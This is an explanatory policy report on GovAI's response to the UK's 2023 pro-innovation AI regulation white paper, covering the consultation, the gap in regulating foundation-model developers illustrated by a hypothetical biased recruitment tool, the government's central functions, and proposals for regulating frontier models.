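# GovAI's response to the UK's 2023 AI regulation white paper, and what the government decided

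## The white paper, the consultation and GovAI's submission

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a document in which ministers set out policy before deciding whether to legislate. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took comments until 21 June. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, responded that June. On 6 February 2024, the government published a single reply to all respondents, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation: government response to consultation* (2024).

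Three points in the white paper were open to dispute: whether existing regulators could cope with AI, how much central government should help them, and whether the companies building the most capable models needed their own rules. No copy of GovAI's submission has been found, so its exact title, authors, length and recommendations are unknown. It is also unclear whether the submission represented the views of the organisation or only those of the people who wrote it. This report therefore has to draw GovAI's views on the three points from other documents, which have different dates and authors.

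### What the white paper proposed

Ministers began from a practical complaint. AI is a general-purpose technology, its uses cut across the remits of many regulators, and companies had told the government that the resulting patchwork of legal requirements was uncertain and inconsistent. The EU was then negotiating a general law on AI. The UK chose to leave the work with the bodies that already supervised medicines, finance, data protection and so on, and to give all of them the same five principles:

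- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably and withstand attack, and the people responsible should keep checking for risks.
- **Appropriate transparency and explainability:** people should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a suitable degree, how it reaches its results.
- **Fairness:** AI should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unlawfully.
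- **Accountability and governance:** someone identifiable should answer for the system.
- **Contestability and redress:** people whom an AI decision harms should have a way to challenge it.

Each regulator would decide what the principles meant in its field and apply them using its existing powers. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, later did this when it added fairness to its guidance on AI. The principles had no legal force of their own. The government expected to introduce a statutory duty "when parliamentary time allows", which would require regulators to "have due regard" to the principles. It would not do so if monitoring showed that the principles were working without a duty. Central government would take on some supporting functions, such as assessing risks across the economy, but would not create a new AI regulator.

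The other main choice was to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises a long article than when it gives medical advice. A single rule for the chatbot would be too strict for one use or too lax for the other. This is a good argument when the risk comes from the setting, but it works less well when a model brings the same hazard into every setting, because no single sector regulator is then responsible for examining the model.

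The white paper anticipated this difficulty. It said that foundation models, which are trained on very large amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks, needed "careful attention". But it concluded that it would be "premature to take specific regulatory action" on them (quoted in Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). It said that acting then risked stifling innovation, holding back the adoption of AI and distorting the UK's AI industry.

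Ritchie and colleagues trace the government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use, through existing regulators, back to 2018. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government promised to review two alternatives, removing some existing rules or writing new ones across all sectors. In a July 2022 policy paper, it chose common principles with only a small coordinating layer at the centre. Respondents to that paper often asked for more coordination, and the government proposed the central functions in response.

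### GovAI and what it published

According to its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI has worked on its mission since 2016 and left Oxford University in 2021. It produces research and advice for governments and companies, and trains people for jobs in AI policy. In 2023 it spent $3.9 million, and its largest funder was the foundation Open Philanthropy. It had 25 people by May 2024. GovAI was also fairly close to DSIT, the department it was advising. During 2023 it wrote memos for UK policymakers and lent staff to DSIT. The report gives no dates for these secondments, so they may have started only after the consultation closed.

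The same report lists seven items of policy advice from January 2023 to March 2024. Six concern American policy, and the seventh responds to a different British exercise, the Future of Compute Review, which looked at the country's need for computing power. The white paper submission does not appear there or in GovAI's dated list of posts. Its absence proves little, since GovAI also mentions memos to UK officials that it does not list.

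These are the documents that come nearest to filling the gap:

- **GovAI's response to the Future of Compute Review**, issued in the organisation's own name. It recommended "structured access" to AI systems (letting outsiders use a model under controls that limit misuse) and, if the government set up a compute fund, extra review for anyone seeking large amounts of computing power.
- **A post of 16 June 2023** by Nikhil Mulani and Jess Whittlestone, which proposed that leading AI labs share information with the Office for Artificial Intelligence, the government's AI policy unit at the time.
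- ***Frontier AI Regulation***, a paper of July 2023 by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, several of them from GovAI. It set out an initial set of safety standards for the most capable models and considered enforcement powers for supervisory authorities and a licensing regime.
- ***From Turing to Tomorrow***, in which Ritchie and colleagues, all three writing from GovAI, call for a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development.

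These sources differ in their value as evidence. Only the response to the compute review represents GovAI as an organisation, but it covers a narrow subject. The 2025 history covers the right subject but was written after two more years of events. The July paper has many authors from other institutions, who presumably did not all want the same things. The post on information-sharing is probably the best guide to what people around GovAI wanted to tell British officials that month, since it came out five days before the consultation closed and addressed the UK government directly.

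The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, did publish its response to the white paper, but it would be a guess to treat that response as a copy of GovAI's. CLTR recommended a voluntary pilot in which leading labs would share information with the government about their models' capabilities and their use of computing power. This is close to the proposal in the June post, and Whittlestone, who co-wrote the post, also co-wrote CLTR's comment on the government response in 2024.

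### Twelve weeks in 2023

The white paper dated quickly. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. Around the time the white paper came out, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training any AI system larger than OpenAI's GPT-4. Its signatories included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and a British technology investor, Ian Hogarth. They also asked for new regulators dedicated to AI, which the white paper had just ruled out for the UK.

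Sunak's government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its original purpose was largely economic: to secure "sovereign capabilities" for the UK and spread the use of safe and reliable models, partly through public procurement. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak to discuss existential risk (the risk that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). They suggested that the UK could host an international summit. On 30 May all three signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

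In June, Sunak announced that the UK would hold the first international AI Safety Summit that autumn, and said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The government turned the taskforce towards safety and put Hogarth in charge of it. So within about three months, a signatory of a letter asking for a pause was running the government's main project on foundation models. DSIT was still collecting comments on the white paper, which called specific regulation of those models premature.

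In Parliament Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, called the white paper "toothless exhortation" and complained that it left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. Legal scholars at the University of Bristol remarked that it might seem obsolete before the consultation had ended, but that ministers had not abandoned it and were presenting the new safety work as part of the same approach. That seems right, since the summit and the taskforce changed the government's concerns but not who regulated what. Anyone writing to DSIT in June could reasonably hope that regulators' responsibilities would change too.

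The government also changed its terms. In March it wrote about foundation models. By the summit in November it was using "frontier AI" for models that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. In February 2024 it settled on "highly capable general-purpose AI", which the government response defines in nearly the same words, except that it specifies foundation models. The response has separate categories for highly capable narrow AI, which is very strong in one field such as biology, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps.

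Both official definitions cover whichever models are as good as the best of the moment, so a model drops out when better ones appear, however dangerous it is. Anderljung and his co-authors had used "frontier" differently in July 2023, for models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Under their definition, an older model can still count, and a new model that leads every benchmark might not count if it isn't dangerous. The EU instead set a threshold for the computing power used in training, initially 10^25 operations. In 2023 the three approaches would have covered much the same handful of models, but they cover increasingly different ones as models with the capabilities of the 2023 leaders become cheaper to build.

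### Who answered, and how the government counted them

The UK government's consultation page, *AI regulation* (2023), lists seven topics: the principles, the statutory duty, the central functions, education and awareness, legal responsibility along the chain from developer to user, foundation models, and a "sandbox" where companies could test products with regulators' help. DSIT asked 33 questions on these topics, 12 with fixed answers and 21 inviting free text.

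DSIT received 409 written responses. After removing blanks, spam and duplicates, it had 359, of which 209 came through an online survey and 150 by email. Officials also spoke to 364 people in roundtables, bilateral meetings and other sessions. The largest group of written responses came from businesses, trade unions and trade associations, followed by private individuals, then universities, research groups and think tanks. A number of responses from the creative industries, mostly about copyright, were identical or nearly so, and DSIT counted them like any others. The department warned that the sample may not represent public opinion.

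Of the 150 emailed responses, DSIT included the 66 that followed the survey's questions in its statistics, along with the survey answers. Officials read the other 84 only for their arguments. If GovAI emailed a free-standing memo, as policy organisations often do, its view is in none of the totals. Any "majority" in the government response is therefore based on at most 275 submissions, and usually on fewer, since not everyone answered every question. The response also defines "many" as a large group that was still under half, "some" as between a tenth and a fifth, and "a few" as fewer than that.

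Even the majorities can be hard to interpret. The white paper originally asked whether requiring organisations to disclose their use of AI "would adequately ensure transparency". On 4 July 2023, thirteen days after the consultation closed, DSIT corrected this to "would improve transparency", which is much easier to agree with. The government response prints the corrected question but reports that most respondents agreed disclosure would "adequately ensure" transparency. It is unclear which wording respondents had in mind.

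Annex B of the government response lists 207 respondents, and GovAI is not among them. We can infer very little from this, because DSIT listed only people and organisations that had used the online survey and consented to publication. CLTR is also missing, even though its submission is public.

In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Donelan (2024) said that AI companies and leading safety experts had "welcomed and endorsed" the government's approach, and named CLTR and GovAI among the supporters. Her foreword to the government response has almost the same passage without those two names. She did not say which parts of the approach GovAI had endorsed or where it had done so, and CLTR's case suggests that "endorsed" did not necessarily mean full agreement. CLTR endorsed the central function for monitoring and evaluation, but it also urged the government to start preparing to regulate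 frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the white paper's view that specific action on foundation models was premature. Donelan counted that response as support, and she may have counted something similar from GovAI.

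## The limits of relying on existing regulators

Ministers left AI to existing regulators because the risk depends mostly on what people use a system for, and because the bodies that already supervise those uses know what tends to go wrong. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), for instance, had already begun a programme on software and AI in medical devices in 2021. A new AI regulator would have had to learn about medical devices, mortgages and school exams from scratch. Ritchie and colleagues recount that the Royal Society took a similar view in 2017. It thought overarching rules for AI would be inappropriate but particular uses might need restricting.

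In its 2021 strategy, the government acknowledged that relying on existing regulators could lead to contradictory approaches across sectors and to overlapping mandates that burden companies unnecessarily. The following year, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that regulators lacked AI expertise, had tight resources and coordinated poorly. Money and better organisation could fix most of these problems, but GovAI described one that would remain even if every regulator were excellent.

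The government can also rely on existing regulators while giving them new powers. When it legislated on online harms, it dropped its plan for a new regulator and amended the Online Safety Bill to give more powers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. In the AI white paper, it gave regulators five principles but no new powers.

### Where the rules stop

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, from July 2025, is the fullest GovAI account of the problem. What follows is based on that paper and may differ from what GovAI told DSIT in 2023.

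Ritchie and colleagues note that existing rules mostly bind the organisation that uses an AI system, such as a bank, a hospital or an employer. Many of these systems run on another company's general-purpose model, and everyone who builds on that model inherits its flaws. They think the developer is better placed to find these flaws, because customers may have less technical expertise and less information about how the model works. They also think it is better placed to fix them, because it can adjust the training data or teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They say that customers can do neither. This is a little too strong, because some developers let customers train a model further on their own data, but a firm that buys a finished product usually can't. The regulator that supervises the customer may have no authority over the developer, or authority over only a small part of what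 the developer does.

GovAI's second argument, which it calls more speculative, is about scale. Few companies can afford to compete at the frontier, so many applications may come to depend on a handful of models, and a failure in one could spread through much of the economy. GovAI compares this risk to the one posed by the largest banks, which the state regulates directly for similar reasons.

Even when a problem involves no developer, it can be unclear which regulator is responsible. Misleading political content made with AI could be a matter for Ofcom, the Electoral Commission or neither. AI agents also make liability harder to decide, because UK law often bases it on what a person knew, expected or intended, and someone who uses an agent may not know what it will do. Ritchie and colleagues would rather settle general principles of criminal liability for agents than amend the Computer Misuse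 Act, the Fraud Act and dozens of other statutes one at a time. They think a sector-specific response could be better where agents disrupt a particular market.

### Count Your Pennies Ltd

The UK government's response included a hypothetical case that illustrates the gap. Count Your Pennies Ltd, an accountancy firm, buys an off-the-shelf recruitment tool from a British company called Quantum Talent Technologies. The tool shortlists candidates from their application forms. It is built on a powerful foundation model from a company outside the UK, which trained the model on biased historical employment data. The tool rejects a Ms Smith, who is clearly suited to the job. She asks the recruiting manager why, gets an unsatisfactory answer and files a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates.

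Ms Smith can pursue Count Your Pennies. The law commonly holds the last organisation in the chain liable, and under equality law it can be difficult to hold anyone else liable. Quantum, one step up the chain, may also be liable in limited circumstances. She has no clear way to pursue the company that trained the model, although the bias began there.

Regulators don't do much better:

- **The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC)** enforces equality law, so it runs into the same difficulty as Ms Smith.
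- **The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO)** has used data protection law against organisations whose AI systems process personal data. It could look at how the firm handled her application. It might have a case against the developer too if the training data identified real people, though the developer is abroad.
- **The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA)** takes the view that competition and consumer law applies to developers as well as deployers. But Ms Smith was applying for a job and hadn't bought anything, so consumer law probably offers her little.

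Suppose a hospital uses software built on the same model. The government describes this situation elsewhere in its response, with one biased model behind automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If the hospital's software counts as a medical device, the MHRA can require its manufacturer to take it off the market, and serious breaches can lead to prosecution. That would protect patients from that product, but the model would be unchanged and the recruitment tool would go on rejecting people like Ms Smith. Each regulator could handle its own case competently without anyone correcting the model behind both.

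Existing law gives Ms Smith someone to sue, and she may well win, but it puts no pressure on the company that could correct the fault. A defender of the present law could answer that contracts pass the pressure up the supply chain, since Count Your Pennies can demand guarantees from Quantum, and Quantum from the developer. That might work for a large bank, but a small accountancy firm is unlikely to get far with it when it may not even know whose model it is using.

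The government was worried about adoption as well as harm, and presented the case as an example of liability holding back the use of AI, presumably because firms will hesitate to buy tools if they are liable for defects they can't see. Ritchie and colleagues use a similar recruitment example and also find it unclear whether the developer, the deployer or both should be responsible. They report the Trades Union Congress's concern that individual workers could be held liable for what their employer's system does.

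They add that it may be harder to prove discriminatory intent against an algorithm than against a person. That probably overstates the problem, because a claim of indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 does not depend on intent. But a rejected candidate would still need evidence of how the tool treats whole groups of applicants, which she is unlikely to have. They propose only to update existing discrimination law, including the rules on liability, and advise against separate rules for AI. So although they want a new regulator for frontier development, they would keep much of the white paper's approach for ordinary uses.

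### What the government conceded

In February 2024 the UK government kept its approach of relying on existing regulators for "the large majority of AI systems", but it conceded much of the argument about the most capable general-purpose systems. It accepted that these systems "do not currently fit neatly within the remit of any one regulator", that many regulators can struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train them, and that the organisations using them may not be well placed to spot or reduce the risks. It also said these developers face "the least clear legal responsibilities". It was less concerned about highly capable narrow systems, which it thought more likely to fall within a single regulator's remit.

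Cooley's *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation* interprets the government's response to mean that existing rules might miss risks at the stage when companies develop foundation models, and that any binding requirements would fill that gap.

All this is very close to GovAI's account, but the similarity does not show that GovAI persuaded the government. The response came out seventeen months before the chapter, and Ritchie and colleagues cite a 2023 DSIT publication for the claim that developers are better placed than users. The idea was also common at the time of the consultation. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, praised the white paper in its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* for recognising that foundation models might need different regulation from applications in a single sector.

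### The duty, the plans and the money

The white paper had left open the possibility of a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles. Some respondents wanted to go further. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, a research centre at Cambridge, called for the principles to be mandatory in its *Written evidence submitted to Office for Artificial Intelligence on AI regulation* (2023). By autumn 2023, the government had indicated that any AI legislation would most likely take the form of a due-regard duty, according to Allen & Overy's *UK AI regulation*.

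The UK government put off deciding whether to introduce a duty. It acknowledged that many respondents saw benefits in one, but said that a non-statutory approach offered "critical adaptability" while it was still setting up the framework. It would keep the question under review and decide based partly on what regulators published about their plans and partly on a review of their powers.

A duty would have helped where a regulator had the power to deal with an AI problem but was neglecting it, because the regulator would have had to take the principles into account. It would have done little for Ms Smith, though, because a duty to consider fairness does not give the EHRC any new power over a foreign developer. Much of the argument about the duty therefore did not address GovAI's point.

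The government wrote to thirteen regulators and to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department, and asked each to publish an update on its approach to AI by 30 April 2024. The thirteen included the EHRC, the ICO, the MHRA, the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the schools inspectorate Ofsted. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals in England, was not among them. The government encouraged these bodies to cover:

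- what they were doing to follow the white paper;
- the AI risks in the sectors and activities they regulate;
- how their present skills and structures compared with what they needed;
- their plans for the next twelve months.

The FCA, the ICO and the CMA were among the regulators that published updates that April. Asking regulators to compare their skills with their needs was useful because it invited them to admit shortcomings in public. But they were asked only about risks in their own fields, so the updates are poorly suited to finding problems that fall outside every regulator's field.

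The government admitted that some regulators were less prepared than others, and it also offered regulators £10 million for research and practical tools. An equal split would give each of the fourteen bodies about £700,000, although the government meant them to collaborate and did not promise equal shares. PoliticsHome reported that the money came out of £100 million of existing funding, with nearly £90 million going to nine research hubs and a partnership with the United States. By comparison, the Foundation Model Taskforce had received £100 million the year before. The government was also exploring more flexible pay at regulators. This could help more than a one-off fund if the difficulty is hiring people whom AI companies also want.

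The review of regulators' powers was the measure most directly relevant to the gap. According to *Artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how government works, the UK government had already foreseen in the white paper a need to strengthen and clarify regulators' mandates. In 2024 the government promised to work with departments and regulators to identify where a regulator's powers or remit fall short. Its timetable listed this as ongoing work, with no deadline and no commitment to publish anything.

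Ritchie and colleagues, whose history runs to the middle of 2025, mention the government's guidance and funding for regulators but no completed review. This is weak evidence that no review was completed, because they don't discuss the regulators' updates either. The Conservatives lost office in July 2024 without introducing the duty. Labour has mainly pressed regulators to promote growth, and in January 2025 it changed the leadership of the CMA after finding the CMA's growth plans insufficient.

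### Banks and law professors

Business groups generally liked the white paper's approach. The CBI, an employers' organisation, called a light-touch system led by sector regulators "the right decision" in *Why the business voice needs to be heard on AI regulation*, particularly compared with the EU's more rigid law. The view of UK Finance (2023), which represents banks and other financial firms, is a better test of GovAI's argument, because the approach ought to work in finance. UK Finance's members already have experienced regulators and, as it pointed out, the firms deploying AI hold most of the regulatory obligations.

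UK Finance asked the government to monitor the supply chain so that firms could get the information they needed from vendors, while respecting the vendors' intellectual property. It also proposed assurance tools and documentation that would work across sectors. These measures would close part of the gap. A bank with reliable test results can refuse a product or keep it out of lending decisions, but it still can't retrain the model, and principles without legal force do not oblige a vendor to share anything.

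UK Finance also thought that existing regulation potentially missed generative AI available to the public online, and that the government should review this as a priority. When someone asks a public chatbot about a pension, for example, there may be no bank or adviser for the FCA to supervise. GovAI's argument therefore holds up fairly well, since even a body representing the firms best served by sector regulators thought those regulators' coverage might not extend to general-purpose systems.

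Sanchez-Graells and colleagues at the University of Bristol's Centre for Global Law and Innovation went much further in *Response to the UK’s March 2023 White Paper*. They disputed that the model was balanced or proportionate, that it used regulators' skills, and that the principles improved on the existing "complex patchwork of legal requirements". The last objection seems right, since principles that change no law cannot remove an inconsistency between two laws. At most, they might lead regulators to interpret both laws similarly.

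The evidence on regulators' skills is mixed. The ICO, the CMA and the MHRA all did serious work on AI without any new duty, and the MHRA started before the white paper, but the government admitted that some regulators were unprepared. Just before the consultation closed, Sanchez-Graells (2023) observed that the biggest developments in AI regulation were taking place outside the existing regimes, which is consistent with the relative size of the taskforce's budget.

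The Bristol criticism does not depend on foundation models. If it is correct, Ms Smith could fare badly even if Count Your Pennies had built a simple tool itself and every relevant regulator was entitled to act.

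## The central functions

The government's remedy for risks that fall between regulators was to have people in Whitehall look for them. In the white paper, the UK government listed seven functions for the centre:

- **Monitoring and evaluation:** gather evidence on whether the whole framework was working, and advise ministers when it needed changing.
- **Coherent implementation:** write guidance for regulators, find out which of them lacked the remit, powers or skills to apply the five principles, and resolve conflicting interpretations that were holding back innovation.
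- **Risk assessment across sectors:** keep a register of AI risks for the whole economy, rank them, and work out with regulators who was responsible for new or disputed ones.
- **Support for innovators:** help companies through the rules, partly by means of the sandbox.
- **Education and awareness:** give guidance to businesses, consumers and the general public.
- **Horizon scanning:** follow trends in AI and ask researchers and companies what was coming.
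- **International interoperability:** track how well the UK's principles fitted with foreign rules and technical standards.

Ministers wanted the risk function to have a wide scope, including unlikely but very severe risks. Their examples were biosecurity and the existential risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at most economically valuable work). The white paper therefore gave officials the job of watching for the most severe harms foundation models might cause, even though it called action on those models premature. The team would include computer scientists and help smaller regulators that had no AI specialists of their own.

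There is a good case for pooling expertise like this. At a House of Lords hearing in October 2023, a speaker pointed out that rules on matters such as fake customer reviews usually specify outcomes for consumers and ignore the technology behind them. That approach is harder to apply to language models, because a regulator may need to understand how a model works and how its developer built it before it can tell why the outcomes are bad. It would be wasteful for every regulator to acquire that knowledge separately.

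Ofcom, the CMA, the ICO and the FCA already worked together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which dates from 2020. But the forum had only those four members, and ministers noted that it was not designed to carry out all seven central functions. They decided to start the work inside government and consider later whether an independent body would do it better.

### What GovAI's researchers wanted from the centre

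The closest guide here is again *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, a June 2023 post that GovAI published as the views of its two authors, Mulani and Whittlestone. They complained that the government "cannot see advances in AI capabilities coming". They expected officials, who had reacted hastily to ChatGPT, to do the same with each new model unless someone in government had advance notice.

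The post proposed a small team of one policy manager and two subject-matter experts, who would study information that leading AI labs supplied voluntarily. The team would send recommendations to regulators, technical standards bodies and the government's security and scientific advisers. Outside organisations could comment on the recommendations. The experts could come on secondment, and the post said GovAI would be willing to take part or help arrange this.

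Mulani and Whittlestone's view of where the team should sit was close to the white paper's. They thought the Office for Artificial Intelligence was the natural home, but would also have accepted the Foundation Model Taskforce or a more independent body like the information-sharing partnership at the National Cyber Security Centre. They didn't object to a central function, but worried that it wouldn't know enough. They didn't discuss a risk register, public education or how to evaluate the framework as a whole. A team of three might be enough to follow a handful of labs, but it could hardly monitor AI risks across an entire economy.

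They asked for no new powers either, because they feared that compulsory or duplicated requests might reduce the amount and quality of the information labs were willing to share. Other respondents wanted compulsion. The Publishers Association, the trade body for British publishers, argued in *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023) that central monitoring would need a power to make AI companies report data. The publishers are probably right when a company has something to lose by being open. A lab may willingly tell officials how capable its next model will be but be reluctant to describe a fault that could get its customers sued.

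### Following the biased model

The central functions were meant to handle problems like the one posed by the foreign foundation model behind both Count Your Pennies' recruitment tool and the hospital software.

Ms Smith's complaint might reach the EHRC, and a report of unequal treatment at the hospital might reach the MHRA, each as a complaint about a single product. To recognise that both came from the same fault, the central team would have to know that the two products used the same model, and the government did not propose to require anyone to tell it. Ministers planned to use data that regulators already collected, and to learn from other industries how to record failures and near misses. That could work well in time, but at the start the team would have depended on both regulators having thought to ask which model a supplier was using.

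If the team did make the connection, it would then have to judge how serious the problem was. It could do part of this without special powers, by paying for access to the model like any other customer and testing how the model treats applications from different groups. But testing wouldn't show how many employers and hospitals relied on the model. The developer would know at least its direct customers, though it would be free to withhold the list. Ministers said that a pro-innovation approach meant "tolerating a certain degree of risk", so the team would have to rank this problem against others. Without a rough count of the people affected, the ranking would be mostly guesswork.

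The next step was to find a regulator to deal with it. In the white paper, the UK government used its own hypothetical example, a company called Good AI Recruitment Limited. The EHRC, the ICO and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate would work with others on joint guidance for such firms, perhaps covering how to check suppliers, detect bias and offer redress. Similar guidance would help Count Your Pennies put better questions to Quantum, but it wouldn't bind the developer. The central team could only identify possible remedies for that, such as a wider remit for one of the regulators, and pass them to ministers.

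Ministers had accepted that regulators could not fix the gap in the rules for self-driving cars alone. British road safety depends on licensing human drivers, which does not help when software does the driving. The government acted on that gap because it wanted a self-driving industry. It is less clear who in Whitehall would have acted on a similar gap for an AI model used in recruitment. Changing a regulator's remit can also take years, and by then the developer might have replaced the model several times.

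Finally, the evaluation team was supposed to measure how well the framework reduced unacceptable risks, and whether regulators were acting disproportionately or holding back innovation. Both are reasonable to measure, but the second is probably much easier, because companies will complain about a heavy-handed regulator, while most people rejected by a biased tool never learn why.

A defender of the white paper could reply that a central team with legal powers would be the new AI regulator that ministers had decided against, and that ministers already have a good deal of influence over regulators without any new law, as Labour showed when it changed the leadership of the CMA. This seems right about regulators, but influence over them does little about a developer abroad.

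### Three lines of defence

CLTR recommended that the central risk function follow the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and other large companies use to manage risk. The first line is the staff who take risks in their daily work, such as those who approve loans, and who are expected to control those risks. The second is a separate risk team, which sets limits, challenges the first line's judgements and watches for dangers that build up across the business. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two lines are doing their jobs and reports to the board so that the managers being checked can't suppress the findings.

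One way to apply the three lines of defence model to the white paper is to treat regulators and government departments as the first line and the central risk function as the second. The government had outlined the second line fairly well but hadn't provided a third, because it would both run the framework and evaluate it, at least initially. An independent evaluator would have been freer to report that the framework was failing or that the risk team had missed something important.

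The analogy is also weaker because a bank's board can order the lending staff to stop making a certain kind of loan, while DSIT has no such authority over the EHRC or the ICO. Ministers had also promised that the central functions would not undermine regulators' independence. The model therefore suits government departments, which answer to ministers, better than it suits regulators.

People at GovAI knew the model too. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* lists two papers by its researcher Jonas Schuett, *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* and *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function*. The second title, at least, is about arrangements inside AI companies, so the papers are weak evidence that GovAI wanted the same arrangement for the UK government.

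### What the government promised in February 2024

The UK government had intended to respond to the consultation in autumn 2023 (Brown, 2024, *Publication of UK Government's Response to its 2023 White Paper*). When it did respond, it announced that it had already begun to build the central function and described five pieces of work. These are best judged against what Mulani and Whittlestone had asked for.

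The risk team came closest to what GovAI had requested. DSIT was recruiting specialists from several disciplines to assess and monitor AI risks across sectors. This met the request for in-house expertise, and the team sat roughly where the post had suggested. It only partly met the request for foresight, which was more the job of the new AI Safety Institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute (2024), which researches the effects of data and AI on society, credited the government with building expertise through both bodies.

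The government also promised targeted consultation on a cross-economy risk register, which Brown expected during 2024. Mulani and Whittlestone had not asked for a register, and it would not have solved their problem, since officials can only enter a risk that somebody has already recognised. It could have helped with the biased model, however, because an entry with no responsible regulator listed would make it harder for everyone to assume that someone else was handling the risk.

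A steering committee of government and regulator representatives, due by spring 2024, partly met the request. It gave the risk team a regular way to put its findings to regulators. But the government didn't mention seats for outside experts, and Mulani and Whittlestone had wanted such experts to be consulted on the recommendations themselves. The government did plan to seek the views of academics, companies and civil society on the register and on its evaluation plan, a narrower role.

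The fourth item, the AI and Digital Hub, had little to do with anything in the June post. Slaughter and May's *New AI rules on the horizon for GenAI* describes it as an advice service from the DRCF's four members, due to start as a pilot that spring. A company with a new product could bring it a question that involved several regulators. Quantum might have used it to ask about data protection and consumer law together. But the four members did not include the EHRC or the MHRA, so the Hub lacked the regulators that specialise in discrimination and medical devices, the two areas where the biased model was most likely to cause trouble.

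The last item was the plan for monitoring and evaluation, which the June post did not discuss. The government offered to consult on how it would assess the framework, which might have exposed weak measures before officials relied on them. It did not offer to let anyone else do the assessment, so the third line of defence was still missing.

### What became of the plans

The risk team outlasted the change of government in July 2024. Around the time of Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, the government told MPs that it had set up a Central AI Risk Function within DSIT, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary from SCL, a British society for technology law. The function's job was to work with the AI Safety Institute and help government departments make AI risks less likely and less harmful.

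That description mentions departments but not regulators. It is only a short summary, and the team may well have kept helping regulators too. But if it is accurate, the function had moved some way from the white paper, where its main purpose was to support regulators and find the gaps between them. A team that works mainly with departments will hear about AI in benefits offices and the armed forces sooner than about a private firm's recruitment software.

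Labour gave some of the coordinating work to the Regulatory Innovation Office, which it opened in October 2024. Ritchie and colleagues describe the office as an agency for speeding up approvals and improving coordination among regulators. Its remit goes well beyond AI, and the government presented the office as a way to promote growth. It could plausibly take over the white paper's work on conflicting rules and support for innovators, but nothing in its stated purpose suggests that it would look for risks that no regulator covers.

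There is much less evidence about the rest. Ritchie and colleagues do not mention the register, the steering committee, the Hub or the evaluation plan, but a short history might easily leave these out even if all of them had gone ahead. It remains unclear whether the committee became a working body, whether DSIT completed the register or the evaluation plan, and how much of the central function still exists in 2026. The register would be the most informative to see, because it would show whether officials ever listed a faulty model shared by many products, and whom they put in charge of it.

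## Rules for developers of frontier models

Only the developer of the biased model could have retrained it, though officials could have entered it in a risk register. GovAI's own research was closest to the part of the white paper about what the law should require of such companies. The contents of GovAI's submission to DSIT are unknown, including what it asked for on this point.

The best substitute is *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung and others. It is not a statement of GovAI policy, and some of its authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have had to follow the rules. GovAI later called it one of the earliest and most thorough discussions of the case for regulating frontier AI, and said experts had cited it in testimony to both houses of the US Congress.

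### Why release matters so much

Anderljung and his co-authors argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. A developer trains a language model on an enormous amount of text instead of programming its skills one by one, and then has to test what the model has learned. The UK government later accepted that developers do not always know what a model can do before they test it. Testers can also miss capabilities, because users try things that nobody in the lab thought of, and because a model may be able to do more once someone connects it to other software. This means a law can't list the dangerous models in advance, so someone has to examine each one, and probably again later.

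Misuse is also hard to prevent. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding ways round the refusals. Some requests are hard to judge because the same question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who wants to cause harm.

The remaining concern was that capabilities spread. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying one is cheap because the finished model is a set of files. Once thousands of people have downloaded those files, nobody can recall them. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues addressed this problem in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report that GovAI highlighted among its work that year. They accepted that open release had brought substantial benefits, but argued that for some models likely to appear soon, the risks might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

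### What developers would have to do

Before release, Anderljung and his co-authors wanted developers to assess a model's risks, let outside experts examine its behaviour, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. After release, developers would have to watch for and respond to new information about what the model could do and how people were using it. If tests showed that a model gave real help to someone planning a cyberattack, for example, the developer might hold it back or offer it only to vetted customers. If users got round the restrictions on a released model, the developer would have to tighten them or withdraw the model.

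These duties would be hard to enforce if the authorities didn't know which models were in training, so the paper also called for developers to register and report to regulators. This went further than Mulani and Whittlestone's June post, which had proposed that labs share information voluntarily, although Whittlestone co-wrote both.

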